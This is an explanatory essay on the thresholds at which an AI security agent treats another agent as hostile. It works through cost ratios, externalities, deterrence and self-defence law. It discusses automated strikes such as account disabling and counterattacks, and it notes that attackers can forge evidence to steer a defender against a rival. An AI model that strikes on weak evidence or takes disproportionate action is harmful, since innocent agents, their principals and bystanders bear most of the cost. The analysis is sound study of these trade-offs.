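# Treating Another Agent as Hostile: Private and Socially Optimal Thresholds

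## What does it mean to set a threshold for treating another agent as hostile?

An agent is a person or computer program that acts on behalf of someone else, its *principal*. For example, a guard acts for a shop, and a security program acts for the company that runs it. An agent sometimes meets another agent that may mean harm. It rarely knows for certain, so it has to decide whether to treat the other agent as hostile based on how probable it is that the other agent is hostile. The *threshold* is the probability above which it does so. An agent with a low threshold responds to weak evidence.

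The principal decides which outcomes count as losses and how large each loss is. A *loss function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for worse outcomes, which the agent tries to keep low. The threshold follows from the loss function by simple arithmetic. Most of that arithmetic comes from medicine, where doctors treat patients without being sure of the diagnosis, and from machine learning, where predicted probabilities have to be turned into decisions. It applies to security with little change.

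### A warehouse, a delivery firm and a shared server

Suppose a warehouse company shares a server with a delivery firm. The delivery firm's AI agent reads pick-up times there and books loading bays, while the warehouse company's security agent watches the server for intruders. One night the delivery firm's agent starts requesting customer lists it has never needed and files outside its usual folder. An attacker may have taken it over, or the delivery firm may have given it a new task without telling anyone. The security agent can disable the other agent's account or leave it alone. With two possible explanations and two possible actions, there are four possible outcomes.

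| Outcome | The other agent | The security agent | Cost to the warehouse company | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified response | hostile | disables the account | small, since the attack ends early | the delivery firm's customers may wait for parcels |
| Miss | hostile | holds back | the full damage of the attack | other firms on the server suffer if the attack spreads |
| False alarm | harmless | disables the account | late pick-ups, staff time, an apology | the delivery firm loses access and perhaps business; its customers wait |
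| Correct restraint | harmless | holds back | none | none |

In a false alarm, the delivery firm's agent is the *wrongly targeted agent*, and the response harms both the agent and its principal. The waiting customers are *bystanders* because the response harms them without targeting them. A justified response can harm bystanders too.

Disabling an account is a *defensive response*, meaning any act that burdens another agent because someone has judged it hostile. At the mild end, the security agent could flag the requests for a person to read. It could also refuse them one by one or report the agent to the delivery firm. Microsoft says its security product, Defender, can take stronger measures, such as blocking a suspicious device's communications, cutting a compromised device off from most of the network, or suspending a user's account. *ADAPTD* (Kim, Zhu and Dán, 2026), a design for defending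 a company network, combines a light response that blocks traffic out of a suspicious part of the network with a heavy one that evicts the attacker by reinstalling the computers in every part. The most severe response is a counterattack on the other side's own machines. A *strike* is a response that damages or disables the other agent or its systems. Strikes range from mild ones, such as disabling the account, to severe ones, such as a counterattack.

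### The cost-ratio rule

Three quantities settle when the warehouse company gains from disabling the account:

- *p* is the probability that the other agent is hostile.
- *B* is the loss that the company avoids by stopping a hostile agent.
- *c* is the company's own cost of a false alarm.

With probability *p* the response stops an attack, so its expected benefit is *pB*. With probability 1 − *p* the other agent is harmless and the company pays *c* for nothing, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. Responding pays when

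*pB* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

Multiply out the right-hand side and add *pc* to both sides, which gives *p*(*B* + *c*) > *c*. Then divide by *B* + *c*:

*p* > *c* / (*B* + *c*).

Suppose *B* is $100,000 and *c* is $5,000. The threshold is then 5/105, or about 4.8%, so disabling an agent can be worthwhile even when it is almost certainly harmless. To see why, note that 5/105 is one in 21, and imagine 21 equally suspicious agents, one of which is hostile. Disabling all of them saves the company $100,000 and causes 20 false alarms that cost $5,000 each, so the company breaks even. At any higher probability of hostility, it gains. Elkan (2001) made the same point about card payments in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, where it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate.

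The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *c*, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Medicine uses the same formula with different letters. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's classic version as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by *H* gives the warehouse formula, with *H* in place of *c*.

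Their definitions also help prevent double counting. *B* is the difference in outcome between treating a sick patient and leaving the same patient untreated. If someone at the warehouse company instead entered a gain of 100 for each attack stopped and a loss of 100 for each attack missed, they would count the same attack twice, making *B* 200 and halving the threshold to 2.4%. Elkan found a similar inconsistency in the cost table that came with a widely used German credit dataset, and recommended measuring every entry from one fixed baseline.

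The rule so far allows only two choices, and adding a third can change the threshold a great deal. Suppose the security agent can call a person, who settles the matter at once, at a cost of 2. Calling is then better than holding back once *p* passes 2%, and disabling the account is better than calling only once *p* passes 60%. The option to call raises the probability the agent needs before disabling the account from 4.8% to 60%, although the company's losses have not changed. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which an AI agent must judge whether a failed software test at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, points to a genuine fault. Ignoring a genuine fault wastes two hours of developers' time, withdrawing a sound change wastes one, and asking a person takes a quarter of an hour either way. The agent should ask whenever its probability of a genuine fault is between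 12.5% and 75%. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) had already derived a similar pair of thresholds for doctors who can order a test first.

People take time to investigate, though, and an attacker may do damage in the meantime. If that damage is 10, the upper threshold in the warehouse example falls from 60% to 20%. Security vendors rely on this argument. In a case study of its own product, Microsoft reports that Defender isolated a customer's infected computer 128 seconds after the first alert, without human action.

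### Where an AI agent's threshold comes from

A human guard's sense of how sure to be before treating someone as hostile comes from training, habit and the boss's temper. An AI agent's threshold is easier to trace to its origins, though often nobody has written it down as a number.

The most transparent way to set a threshold is to derive it from an explicit cost table. Kim and colleagues give their defender a table that includes only its own costs: a compromised system, reconfiguration, interrupted business, and unnecessary eviction. Their program simulates how the attack might unfold and chooses an eviction time that keeps the expected total cost low. Anyone who disagrees with the resulting threshold can inspect and dispute the entries.

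A training reward is harder to inspect. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score, and gradually favours whatever scores well. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes a network defender trained this way, with a score that penalises both compromised machines and network functions that the defender itself switches off. In the noisy version of the exercise, about three attack steps showed up falsely at every time step, so a defender that reacted to each would itself have done much of the damage an attacker would. How much suspicion the trained defender tolerates depends on the balance between the two penalties. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) shows that this balance can be delicate. Against one simulated attacker, the penalty for attacks would have had to be roughly 30% higher before any of the tested defenders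 beat a policy of doing nothing. Against another, a trained defender would still have beaten that policy if the penalty had been 30% lower.

Written instructions are vaguer still. Anthropic publishes a document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, and also uses it in training. The document allows Claude to treat other parties' agents "with suspicion if it becomes clear they are being adversarial". "Becomes clear" suggests a probability well above 4.8%, but the document gives no figure, and suspicion is a much milder response than disabling an account. Elsewhere, the document comes close to stating the cost-ratio rule in words. Claude should assume that a live human may be present, because wrongly assuming that nobody is there is the riskier error.

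Instructions can also state outright how bad each outcome is, with mixed success. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight language models to predict outcomes such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, then either act on each prediction or pass the case to a human. The threshold in their study is how confident a model must be in its prediction before acting, rather than a probability of hostility, but both kinds of threshold depend on how bad the possible outcomes are. They told some models that a wrong action is four times as bad as asking a human, which puts the right threshold at 75%. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, that sentence alone raised the share of correct choices from 62.0% to 63.9%. With step-by-step reasoning switched on as well, the share reached 78.8%.

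Even without such a sentence, the models had very different thresholds. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once its predictions were about 53% reliable, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only at 91%. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold, so a company that deploys a model without checking its threshold is using one that nobody chose.

A threshold can also be a product default. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the machine-learning library's documentation, gives the standard cut-off as a probability of 0.5 and warns that this is most likely not optimal for the task at hand. A cut-off of 0.5 suits someone for whom a miss and a false alarm cause equal losses. With that cut-off, the warehouse company would not act at *p* = 40%, accepting an expected loss of 40 to avoid one of 3. Developers of detectors often tune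 them to a statistical score instead. In *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), which presents a detector for malicious agents working among other AI agents, the preferred setting is the one with the best F1. This measure combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, without accounting for the losses from false alarms or missed attacks.

Commercial defaults can commit a customer to a lot of automatic action. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender can automatically contain compromised user accounts* quotes a Microsoft vice president calling the automatic containment of users an "on-by-default capability". Microsoft recommends the fully automatic setting for customers' devices, but the semi-automatic one also lets Defender contain an attack without anyone's approval. Microsoft cites a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions, but this is an average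 over many detections. If 990 detections each had a 99.5% chance of being right and another ten each had a 50% chance, the average would still be 99%, and the product would act on all of them. Microsoft lets customers reverse every automatic action, which lowers *c*, and by the cost-ratio rule a lower *c* justifies a lower threshold.

### How likely, and how sure to be

Two security agents may respond differently to the same odd requests because they disagree about *p*, the probability that the requester is hostile, or because they agree about *p* but have different thresholds. Better evidence can correct a wrong probability, but fixing a wrong threshold means changing the loss function.

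The probability *p* depends on the evidence and on how common hostile agents are. Suppose one agent in a thousand on such servers is hostile, and hostile agents make requests this odd 20 times as often as harmless ones do. Then *p* is about 2%, and the warehouse company's agent should hold back. If one agent in a hundred is hostile, the same requests put *p* at about 17%, and the agent should respond. *B* and *c* play no part in this calculation, because an attack doesn't become more likely by being more damaging. The threshold already reflects the stakes, so an agent that also raises its estimate of *p* when they are high counts them twice.

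Language models do make this error. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models. Each model first estimated how likely an event was from the facts of a case. It then saw the same facts with costs attached and gave both a probability and a decision. The correct threshold for the decision was again the cost-ratio rule. When the models answered without written-out reasoning, mentioning costs moved their stated probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, and between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same answer. Further training reduced both errors considerably, though less reliably when the costs came in an unfamiliar form. The figures are poor evidence about what a leading model would do on the shared server, because these were small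 models working on problems such as student drop-outs and equipment failures, and earlier tests had found the largest models fairly coherent. They do show that an agent's conduct can contradict its stated suspicion, so an auditor needs to check both.

In a related result, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that a model's estimate of its own accuracy was a poor predictor of how readily it acted. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, greatly overestimated its accuracy but still passed most cases to a human.

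In half of the cases, Yamin and colleagues also withheld one or both costs. Those cases have no threshold, so the right answer is to decline to decide. Again answering without written-out reasoning, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11% to 43% of cases.

### Costs that fall on someone else

A loss function can also omit a harm because it falls on someone else. Suppose a car alarm is so sensitive that a passing lorry sets it off at three in the morning. The owner is asleep across town and keeps the setting because it might deter a thief, but the alarm wakes the neighbours. Their lost sleep is an *externality*, a harm or benefit to others that the decision-maker does not count. If the alarm also keeps thieves out of the street, the neighbours' safer cars are a beneficial externality, for which the owner is paid nothing.

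The warehouse company's *c* of 5 covers only its own late pick-ups and staff time. It leaves out the delivery firm's lost business and the delay to customers waiting for parcels. So 4.8% is the company's *private threshold*, which minimises its own expected losses. The *social threshold* minimises the expected losses of everyone affected, and it can be very different.

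## Why does the threshold that suits the principal differ from the one that suits everyone?

The warehouse company leaves two kinds of harm out of its reckoning, and they affect the threshold in different ways:

- *h* is the harm to a wrongly targeted agent and its principal. It arises only in a false alarm.
- *b* is the harm to bystanders. Every response causes it, whether or not the other agent is hostile.

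### Deriving the social threshold

As before, *p* is the probability of hostility, *B* is the company's saving from stopping a hostile agent, and *c* is its own cost of a false alarm. If the agent is hostile, a response saves *B* but costs bystanders *b*, a net saving of *B* − *b*. If the agent is harmless, the response saves nothing and costs *c* + *h* + *b*. Everyone taken together gains from a response when

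*p*(*B* − *b*) > (1 − *p*)(*c* + *h* + *b*).

Multiplying out puts −*pb* on both sides, so those terms cancel. Collecting the remaining terms in *p* gives *p*(*B* + *c* + *h*) > *c* + *h* + *b*, and therefore

*p* > (*c* + *h* + *b*) / (*B* + *c* + *h*).

When *h* and *b* are zero, this reduces to the private threshold. Now suppose a false alarm costs the delivery firm $60,000 and any response costs bystanders $10,000. With *B* at $100,000 and *c* at $5,000, the social threshold is 75/165, or about 45%. Nearly half of the agents would have to be hostile for a response to be worthwhile for everyone together, whereas one in 21 was enough for the company.

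The values 60 and 10 are illustrative, but much smaller values also produce a gap. If a false alarm hurts the delivery firm exactly as much as it hurts the warehouse company, and bystanders lose nothing, the social threshold is 10/110, or 9.1%, which is still almost double the private threshold.

Harm to bystanders can rule out a response altogether. When *b* equals *B*, the social threshold reaches 100%, and when *b* exceeds *B*, no response is worthwhile even if the other agent is certainly hostile. For example, if the only way to stop the intruder were to shut down a server that a hospital also uses, the hospital would be harmed even if the intruder's guilt were certain. But better evidence does reduce the chance of harming a wrongly targeted agent. Raising *h* to 10,000 in the warehouse example lifts the threshold to 99.1%, so an agent more certain than that should still act.

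If an attacker has hijacked the delivery firm's agent, the agent is hostile but the firm is innocent, and the firm may still lose its 60 when the account is disabled. Counting that loss whether the agent is hijacked or harmless reduces the net saving from a justified response to only 30 and raises the social threshold to 75/105, or 71%. The firm would also gain from having its hijacked agent stopped, which lowers the threshold again. The remaining calculations use the simpler case in which only harmless agents' principals suffer *h*, and they ignore the attacker's own losses.

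### Ten thousand encounters

The damage from the gap between the two thresholds depends on how often the evidence puts an agent's probability of hostility between them. Suppose the security agent has 10,000 encounters, 200 (2%) with hostile agents and 9,800 with harmless ones. It reduces the evidence in each encounter to a suspicion score. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for harmless agents and 2 for hostile ones, so the two groups' scores overlap.

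To count errors, we first have to convert each threshold into a cut-off score. With these two curves, a score of *x* is e^(2*x* − 2) times as likely to come from a hostile agent as from a harmless one, where e is about 2.718. The starting odds of hostility, before the score is seen, are 1 to 49. The private threshold corresponds to odds of 5 to 100, so the company responds once the score multiplies the starting odds by 49 × 0.05, or 2.45, which happens at a score of about 1.45. At that cut-off, 7.4% of harmless agents score higher and 29% of hostile ones score lower. The social threshold corresponds to odds of 75 to 90, which puts the cut-off at about 2.85. Only 0.2% of harmless agents score higher than that, but 80% of hostile ones score lower.

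| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Company's losses | Others' losses | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private threshold (4.8%) | 723 | 58 | 9,400 | 52,000 | 61,500 |
| Social threshold (45%) | 21 | 161 | 16,200 | 1,900 | 18,000 |
| Never respond | 0 | 200 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

The losses are in thousands of dollars, rounded to the nearest hundred, so some rows are slightly off when added up.

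At the private threshold, the security agent disables 865 accounts, 723 of which belong to harmless agents. Total losses are about three times what they would be without a security agent. The company still benefits, because its own losses fall from 20,000 to 9,400. Moving to the social threshold would raise the company's losses by about 6,800 and reduce everyone else's by about 50,200, so total losses would fall by roughly 43,400.

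The social threshold is only modestly better than never responding, because the evidence is poor. Few encounters reach the 45% threshold, so four attacks in five still succeed. Nearly all of the 43,400 comes from sparing harmless agents.

Better evidence narrows the difference in results between the two thresholds. If the two averages are four standard deviations apart instead of two, the private threshold produces about 128 false alarms and 8 misses, and the social threshold produces about 17 false alarms and 28 misses. The thresholds stay the same, but far fewer agents fall between them. The excess loss from using the private threshold falls from 43,400 to about 6,500. Total losses at the private threshold fall to about 12,300, so the security agent now does more good than harm even at the threshold the company prefers.

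But the company has too little reason to buy that evidence. At the private threshold, the improvement is worth about 8,000 to the company and 41,200 to everyone else. The company would therefore turn down a better detector priced at 20,000, even though the group as a whole would gain from buying it.

These totals depend heavily on illustrative costs, an assumed 2% share of hostile agents and idealized bell curves. The argument depends more on two other assumptions, that only the company benefits when an attack stops and that the number of attacks stays at 200 whatever the company does. Both are often false, and correcting either one strengthens the case for responding.

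### When stopping an attack protects other people

A company that stops an attack before it spreads also protects the other firms on the server, which usually pay nothing for that protection. If the protection is valuable enough, the principal may already respond too rarely, and raising its threshold would worsen the problem. This is the most serious objection to the calculation above.

Let *e* be the benefit to others from each hostile agent stopped, before subtracting the harm *b* that the response itself causes. A justified response now saves *B* + *e* − *b*, and the same steps as before give a social threshold of

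(*c* + *h* + *b*) / (*B* + *e* + *c* + *h*).

The private threshold is too low while it lies below this one. Comparing the two is easiest as odds. The principal responds at odds of *c* to *B*, whereas everyone together would want at least *c* + *h* + *b* to *B* + *e* − *b*. The principal is therefore too ready to respond when

*c*(*B* + *e* − *b*) < *B*(*c* + *h* + *b*).

Taking *cB* from both sides leaves *c*(*e* − *b*) < *B*(*h* + *b*), and solving for *e* gives the test for the direction of the gap:

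*e* < *B*(*h* + *b*) / *c* + *b*.

In the warehouse example, the limit is 100 × 70/5 + 10, or 1,410. Stopping an attack would have to save other people more than 14 times what it saves the company before the company became too reluctant to disable accounts. The limit is so high because the company bears only 5 of the 75 in harm from a false alarm, or one fifteenth. It becomes too reluctant only if it also receives less than one fifteenth of the net benefit of stopping an attack.

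A principal can ignore everyone else and still choose the threshold that suits everyone, provided others bear the same share of the harm as they receive of the benefit.

Even a value of *e* well below the limit lowers the social threshold. If *e* is 300, an attack does three times as much damage to other firms as to the warehouse company, and the social threshold for disabling the account falls from 45% to 16%. Over the 10,000 encounters, the excess loss from using the private threshold is about 21,700, half the loss when nobody else benefited.

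### The same imbalance in lawsuits

The decision to sue has a similar structure, and economists of law have long studied it. Someone who sues imposes legal costs on the other side, much as a false alarm imposes *h*. The prospect of being sued also makes people more careful, which protects people outside the case, much as *e* does. The plaintiff takes neither effect into account. In *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, Shavell (1981 working paper, published in a law journal in 1982) showed that either effect can be the larger one.

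In his first example, an accident costs its victim $1,000. A potential defendant can cut the probability of causing one from 20% to 10% by spending $50 on precautions, and a lawsuit costs each side $300. Victims sue because they recover $1,000 for $300 in fees. Potential defendants expect this and take precautions. The expected cost per potential defendant is then $50 for precautions, $100 for accidents and $60 for both sides' legal fees, or $210 in total. If nobody sued, nobody would take precautions, and the expected cost would be $200, all from accidents. Lawsuits therefore leave society $10 worse off per potential defendant, even though each victim gains by suing.

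The other example has smaller losses and more effective precautions. An accident costs $100, and spending $1 on precautions reduces its probability from 10% to 1%. A lawsuit costs each side $125, so no victim sues, potential defendants take no precautions, and the expected loss is $10. If victims did sue, the expected total would be $4.50, made up of $1 for precautions, $1 for accidents and $2.50 for lawyers. Spending $250 on lawyers over a $100 accident would be worthwhile because the threat of a lawsuit would prevent nine accidents in ten.

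Making the plaintiff pay both sides' fees would not solve the problem in either example. The first plaintiff would still sue, since $600 is less than $1,000, and the second would have even less reason to. Shavell concluded that no general tax, subsidy or rule for shifting fees makes people sue exactly when they should. Whether they should depends on how much the threat of a lawsuit reduces accidents in their situation, and a uniform charge doesn't vary with that.

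Shavell found that claims are more likely to be socially worthwhile when settling costs the two sides less than a trial. If each side in the first example spent $100 on settling instead of $300 on a trial, the total would fall from $210 to $170, and pressing claims would be better than letting them go. *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* (Shavell, 1997) extended the argument to the choice between settlement and trial, and to how much each side spends at trial.

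The comparison with the warehouse company is imperfect. Damages move money from the defendant to the plaintiff, so the plaintiff's $1,000 is no gain to society. The accident has already happened by the time anyone sues, so a lawsuit benefits society only by making others careful. Stopping an attack in progress, however, prevents a real loss immediately. A security agent's private motive therefore matches the social benefit more closely than a plaintiff's does, though it can still be far too strong.

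### Free-riding and diverted attacks

The size and sign of *e* depend on whether attackers give up or move on to someone else when a victim defends itself.

Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams, in *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*, model the case where attackers give up. Attackers keep joining in until the expected reward from another attack is no greater than its cost. When one firm spends more on defence, attacks succeed less often on average, so some attackers drop out and every firm faces fewer attacks. The firm that paid receives only part of the benefit, so each firm prefers to rely on the others' spending, and they all spend too little.

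The main example is Conficker, a computer worm that infected between 9 and 15 million machines at its peak in early 2009. It did relatively little damage to the machines it infected and used them to attack larger systems, for instance by flooding them with traffic. For a call centre with hundreds of infected computers, removing the worm cost more than leaving it in place. Many firms therefore delayed removing it, and nearly four years after its release, 1.7 million machines were still infected.

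A firm infected with Conficker had a small *B* and a large *e*. Cleaning its own computers was also unlikely to hurt an innocent outsider, so *h* and *b* were close to zero. Under these conditions, the test predicts too little action. The example is much weaker evidence that firms are too slow to strike, because a strike on the wrong target can do a lot of damage. Much of the economics of security concerns spending on protection in general, and a finding that firms spend too little on it does not establish how suspicious they should be of each other.

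The result also depends on the model's assumption that attackers cannot tell which firms are weak and so spread their attacks evenly. Real attackers often look for the weakest or most valuable target. A firm that improves its defences may then divert them to another firm, as a visible car alarm may send a thief to the next car.

Bono (2026) argues in *The Adversarial Discount* that when attackers pick the target with the highest expected value, firms spend too much on their own defences, because those defences work partly by diverting attacks to others. He says the claim follows from his model by standard economic reasoning, but acknowledges that he has not derived it formally for a population of defenders. In support, he cites Acemoglu and colleagues (2016), who found that targeting by attackers can reverse the usual conclusion that firms underinvest.

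Diversion makes *e* negative. If every attacker the warehouse company shuts out does 50 of damage elsewhere instead, the social threshold for disabling the account rises from 45% to 75/115, or 65%. If the damage elsewhere is 100, disabling the account does not reduce the total damage attackers do and still harms bystanders, so no level of suspicion justifies it.

Which account fits better probably depends on the attack. A worm that spreads to any machine it can reach resembles the attackers Pym and colleagues describe, while a criminal group choosing among warehouse companies resembles those Bono describes. In either case, a response that catches the attackers, or destroys a tool they would have reused, protects others.

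Sharing evidence of attacks also helps other firms. Bono argues that firms share too little of it, and his formal results show why sharing would be valuable. A defender with many systems has to spread its efforts across them, and in the worst version of his model, its defence of each system approaches zero as the number of systems grows. If a sign of attack on one system fully informs detection on all the others, this disadvantage disappears, however many systems there are. A single firm can pool signals from its own systems, but recognising a campaign against many firms takes signals from all of them, and each firm that contributes mostly helps the others.

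### Deterring attackers who might not be caught

Readiness to respond can also deter attacks. If attackers expect the warehouse company to act on weak evidence, some may never try, in which case the number of attacks is not fixed at 200, as assumed.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, studied this problem for cyberattacks between states, where the victim often can't tell who is responsible. Their model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The defender then sees an unreliable signal and chooses whom, if anyone, to retaliate against. It can perceive an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker.

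The defender gains *y* from hitting a guilty party and loses 1 − *y* from hitting an innocent one. By the cost-ratio rule, it should retaliate when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − *y*, and Baliga and colleagues derive the same cut-off. A defender with a *y* of one quarter needs to be more than 75% sure of guilt.

An attacker weighs its gain from attacking against the *increase* in its risk of retaliation. Attacking adds no such risk for a party that would have suffered retaliation anyway. With that qualification, a defender with a larger *y* retaliates on weaker evidence and so faces fewer attacks from everyone.

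In the 10,000 encounters with the original evidence, the company disables 71% of hostile agents and 7.4% of harmless ones if it uses the private threshold. Attacking therefore raises an agent's risk of being disabled by about 64 percentage points. At the social threshold, the company disables 20% of hostile agents and 0.2% of harmless ones, so attacking raises the risk by about 19 points. Some agents that the private threshold deters would therefore attack under the higher social threshold.

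Moving to the social threshold saves 43,400, but it may also tempt more attackers. Each additional attack at that threshold costs everyone together about 82, allowing for the few that the company stops, so attacks would have to rise from 200 to about 730 before the extra damage cancelled the saving. Whether attacks would rise that much is an empirical question that depends on how many potential attackers are close to indifferent about attacking.

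Deterrence also doesn't justify lowering the threshold indefinitely. In the same example, the increase in risk peaks at about 68 points when the threshold is 2%, where the company responds to every agent that the evidence makes more suspicious than average. Below 2%, the company adds harmless agents to its list faster than hostile ones, so attacking becomes relatively safer.

#### Deciding in advance

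A defender that decides case by case can set its threshold too high for its own good, even without counting other people's losses. Once an attack has happened, retaliation can no longer deter it, so the defender considers only what retaliation will achieve now. It would often do better to commit beforehand to a tougher policy, for instance by handing the decision to an agent with fixed instructions. Baliga and colleagues prove that with such a commitment, every attacker attacks no more often than before, and usually less.

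The best policy to commit to may nevertheless be more lenient after weak signals. Baliga and colleagues' 2018 draft of the paper has an example with one attacker and two warning signals. The ambiguous signal appears a third of the time whether or not there has been an attack. The strong signal appears half of the time after an attack and a sixth of the time without one. If the defender decides case by case, it retaliates half the time after either signal, and the attacker always attacks. If the defender commits to a policy in advance, it never retaliates after the ambiguous signal and retaliates three quarters of the time after the strong one. This deters the attacker whenever its gain from attacking is low. Retaliating after the ambiguous signal doesn't deter attacks, because attacking doesn't make that signal more likely.

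In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, written for general readers, Baliga and colleagues argue that hitting back hard at every cyberattack risks punishing the wrong party and can escalate a conflict. They therefore recommend that a defender be aggressive when it has the right information and accept that it cannot answer every attack.

#### Better evidence and heavier weapons

Fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence in this model. When the defender rarely detects attacks that didn't happen, each alarm is more credible, and an innocent party has more to lose by attacking. Fewer false alarms also benefit the agents who would otherwise be wrongly targeted.

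Other improvements in evidence can lead to more attacks. Suppose the United States can trace attacks to North Korean servers but sometimes gets a false alarm. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean attackers use, but that appears in just a quarter of their attacks. An apparent attack without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States hesitates to retaliate. In a numerical version by Baliga and colleagues, the probability of an attack rises from a quarter to a third. For a fixed number of attacks, better evidence can only help the defender, as it did in the 10,000 encounters, but once attackers adjust to it, it can help or hurt.

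In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence. A defender who is unsure whom to blame will be tempted to use the milder weapon, and attackers who expect this have less to fear. This is an argument for keeping strikes available rather than relying on warnings alone.

That argument is about how many attacks occur, but a policy can reduce attacks while increasing total losses. When the defender in this model chooses a policy, it considers only how its mistakes harm itself, not how they harm the innocent parties it retaliates against. A more destructive weapon raises *h*, and probably *b* as well, but the defender's calculation includes neither.

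If deterrence doubles the warehouse company's benefit from each justified response, from 100 to 200, the private threshold falls from 4.8% to 2.4% and the social threshold from 45% to 28%. Weaker evidence is then enough to justify a response by either standard, but the company still responds on much weaker evidence than is socially optimal.

#### Hiding behind a suspect

When a defender is unsure who attacked it, one attacker's aggression can also encourage the others. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less, so they attack more too. They may also disguise their attacks as the work of the more aggressive attacker. According to American authorities, a Russian military agency used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea's record made it a convenient suspect. Baliga and colleagues find that, other things being equal,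 attackers prefer to imitate those who are already more aggressive, or whose attacks are easier to detect and identify.

An agent's risk of being wrongly targeted therefore depends partly on how other agents behave. An attacker may even want the defender to hit an innocent rival. Baliga and colleagues extend the model to include such a provocateur, and find that with two potential attackers, a stronger motive to provoke leads both to attack more. If a defender is known to strike on weak evidence, anyone who can forge that evidence can use the defender against a rival.

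Governments have come close to acting against the wrong party because of mistaken identity. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, someone broke into American military computers through Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

### Too ready to strike, too slow to warn

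The test for the direction of the gap compares *e* with a limit that depends on the response. For disabling the delivery firm's account, the limit was 1,410. Suppose the security agent only warns the delivery firm and the other users of the server that something looks wrong. A mistaken warning might cost the delivery firm 2, in staff time and some embarrassment, and bystanders nothing. If *B* and *c* stay at 100 and 5, the limit falls to 100 × 2/5, or 40. If stopping an attack saves other people more than 40, the company warns too rarely.

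If a warning stops only half as many attacks as disabling an account does, the company's benefit and everyone else's both halve, so the comparison between them doesn't change. The cost of a mistaken warning to the company matters more. If that cost is only 1, the company's private threshold falls to about 1% and the limit rises to 200.

In the earlier case, each attack stopped saves others 300, which is far below 1,410 and well above both 40 and 200. With *c* again 5 for either response, the company has a single private threshold of 4.8%, and the 10,000 encounters have the following outcomes.

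| Response | Private threshold | Social threshold | False alarms at the private threshold | False alarms at the social threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the account | 4.8% | 16% | 723 | 166 |
| Send a warning | 4.8% | 1.7% | 723 | about 1,740 |

The company disables more than four times as many harmless agents' accounts as would be best for everyone, and sends fewer than half as many mistaken warnings. More mistaken warnings would be worthwhile because the company would also send more correct ones, and at the social threshold it would fail to warn of 28 attacks instead of 58. The excess loss from using its private threshold is about 21,700 for disabling accounts and 4,800 for warnings.

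A principal that disregards everyone else can therefore strike too readily and also send too few warnings, even with the same evidence. If it demanded stronger evidence before any response to avoid striking too readily, it would send even fewer warnings.

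## What happens when accusers and defenders do not pay for their mistakes?

The warehouse company bears only one fifteenth of the harm from a false alarm, so by this calculation it will respond on very weak evidence. People make comparable decisions when they shoot a suspected attacker, report a bank customer to the authorities or demand that a website remove a file. The law largely determines the consequences they face for each kind of mistake. When lawmakers change those consequences, or regulators raise a fine, researchers can study the effects.

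Responses are much easier to count than mistakes. A rise in responses may mean that people now act on weaker evidence or that they meet more attackers.

### Wider rights to shoot in self-defence

Most US self-defence law descends from English common law, which required people to retreat before using deadly force if they safely could, except in their own home, or "castle". In 2005, Florida extended this exception to public places. Cheng and Hoekstra (2013), in *Does Strengthening Self-Defense Law Deter Crime or Escalate Violence?*, count 21 states that passed such "castle doctrine" or "stand-your-ground" laws between 2000 and 2010. Of these states, 17 removed the duty to retreat anywhere a person has a legal right to be, 13 required courts to presume that the defender's fear was reasonable, and 18 shielded lawful defenders from civil suits.

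A defender who fails to respond to a real attack may be injured or killed, but most of the harm from a false alarm falls on the person shot. The defender's own share, *c*, consists largely of a possible prison sentence, legal fees and any tort damages for shooting by mistake. The new laws reduced *c* but not *h*, the harm to the person shot. By the cost-ratio rule, the private threshold should fall and move further from the social one.

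The duty to retreat also resembles the security agent's option to call a person, an easy alternative that raised the threshold for disabling an account. Someone who can safely walk away also has an easy alternative, and the duty obliges them to use it. Without the duty, a person who finds retreat humiliating can shoot without trying to leave first.

#### Homicide and deterrence

Cheng and Hoekstra compared changes in crime in the adopting states with changes over the same years in other states in the same region. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effects of permanent differences between states and of any trend shared by a whole region. They also controlled for policing, imprisonment, incomes and welfare spending.

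After the laws passed, homicides rose by about 8% relative to other states, or some 600 more deaths a year across the 21 states. Estimates that weighted states by population ranged from 8% to 10%. Estimates that weighted all states equally ranged from 5% to 9% and were too imprecise to rule out no effect. To see how often chance would produce such a result, Cheng and Hoekstra assigned imaginary laws to random states in earlier decades 1,000 times. Fewer than 5% of these trials produced a larger rise than the real laws. Larceny and car theft, which the laws should hardly affect, showed no clear change, so a general rise in crime is an unlikely explanation.

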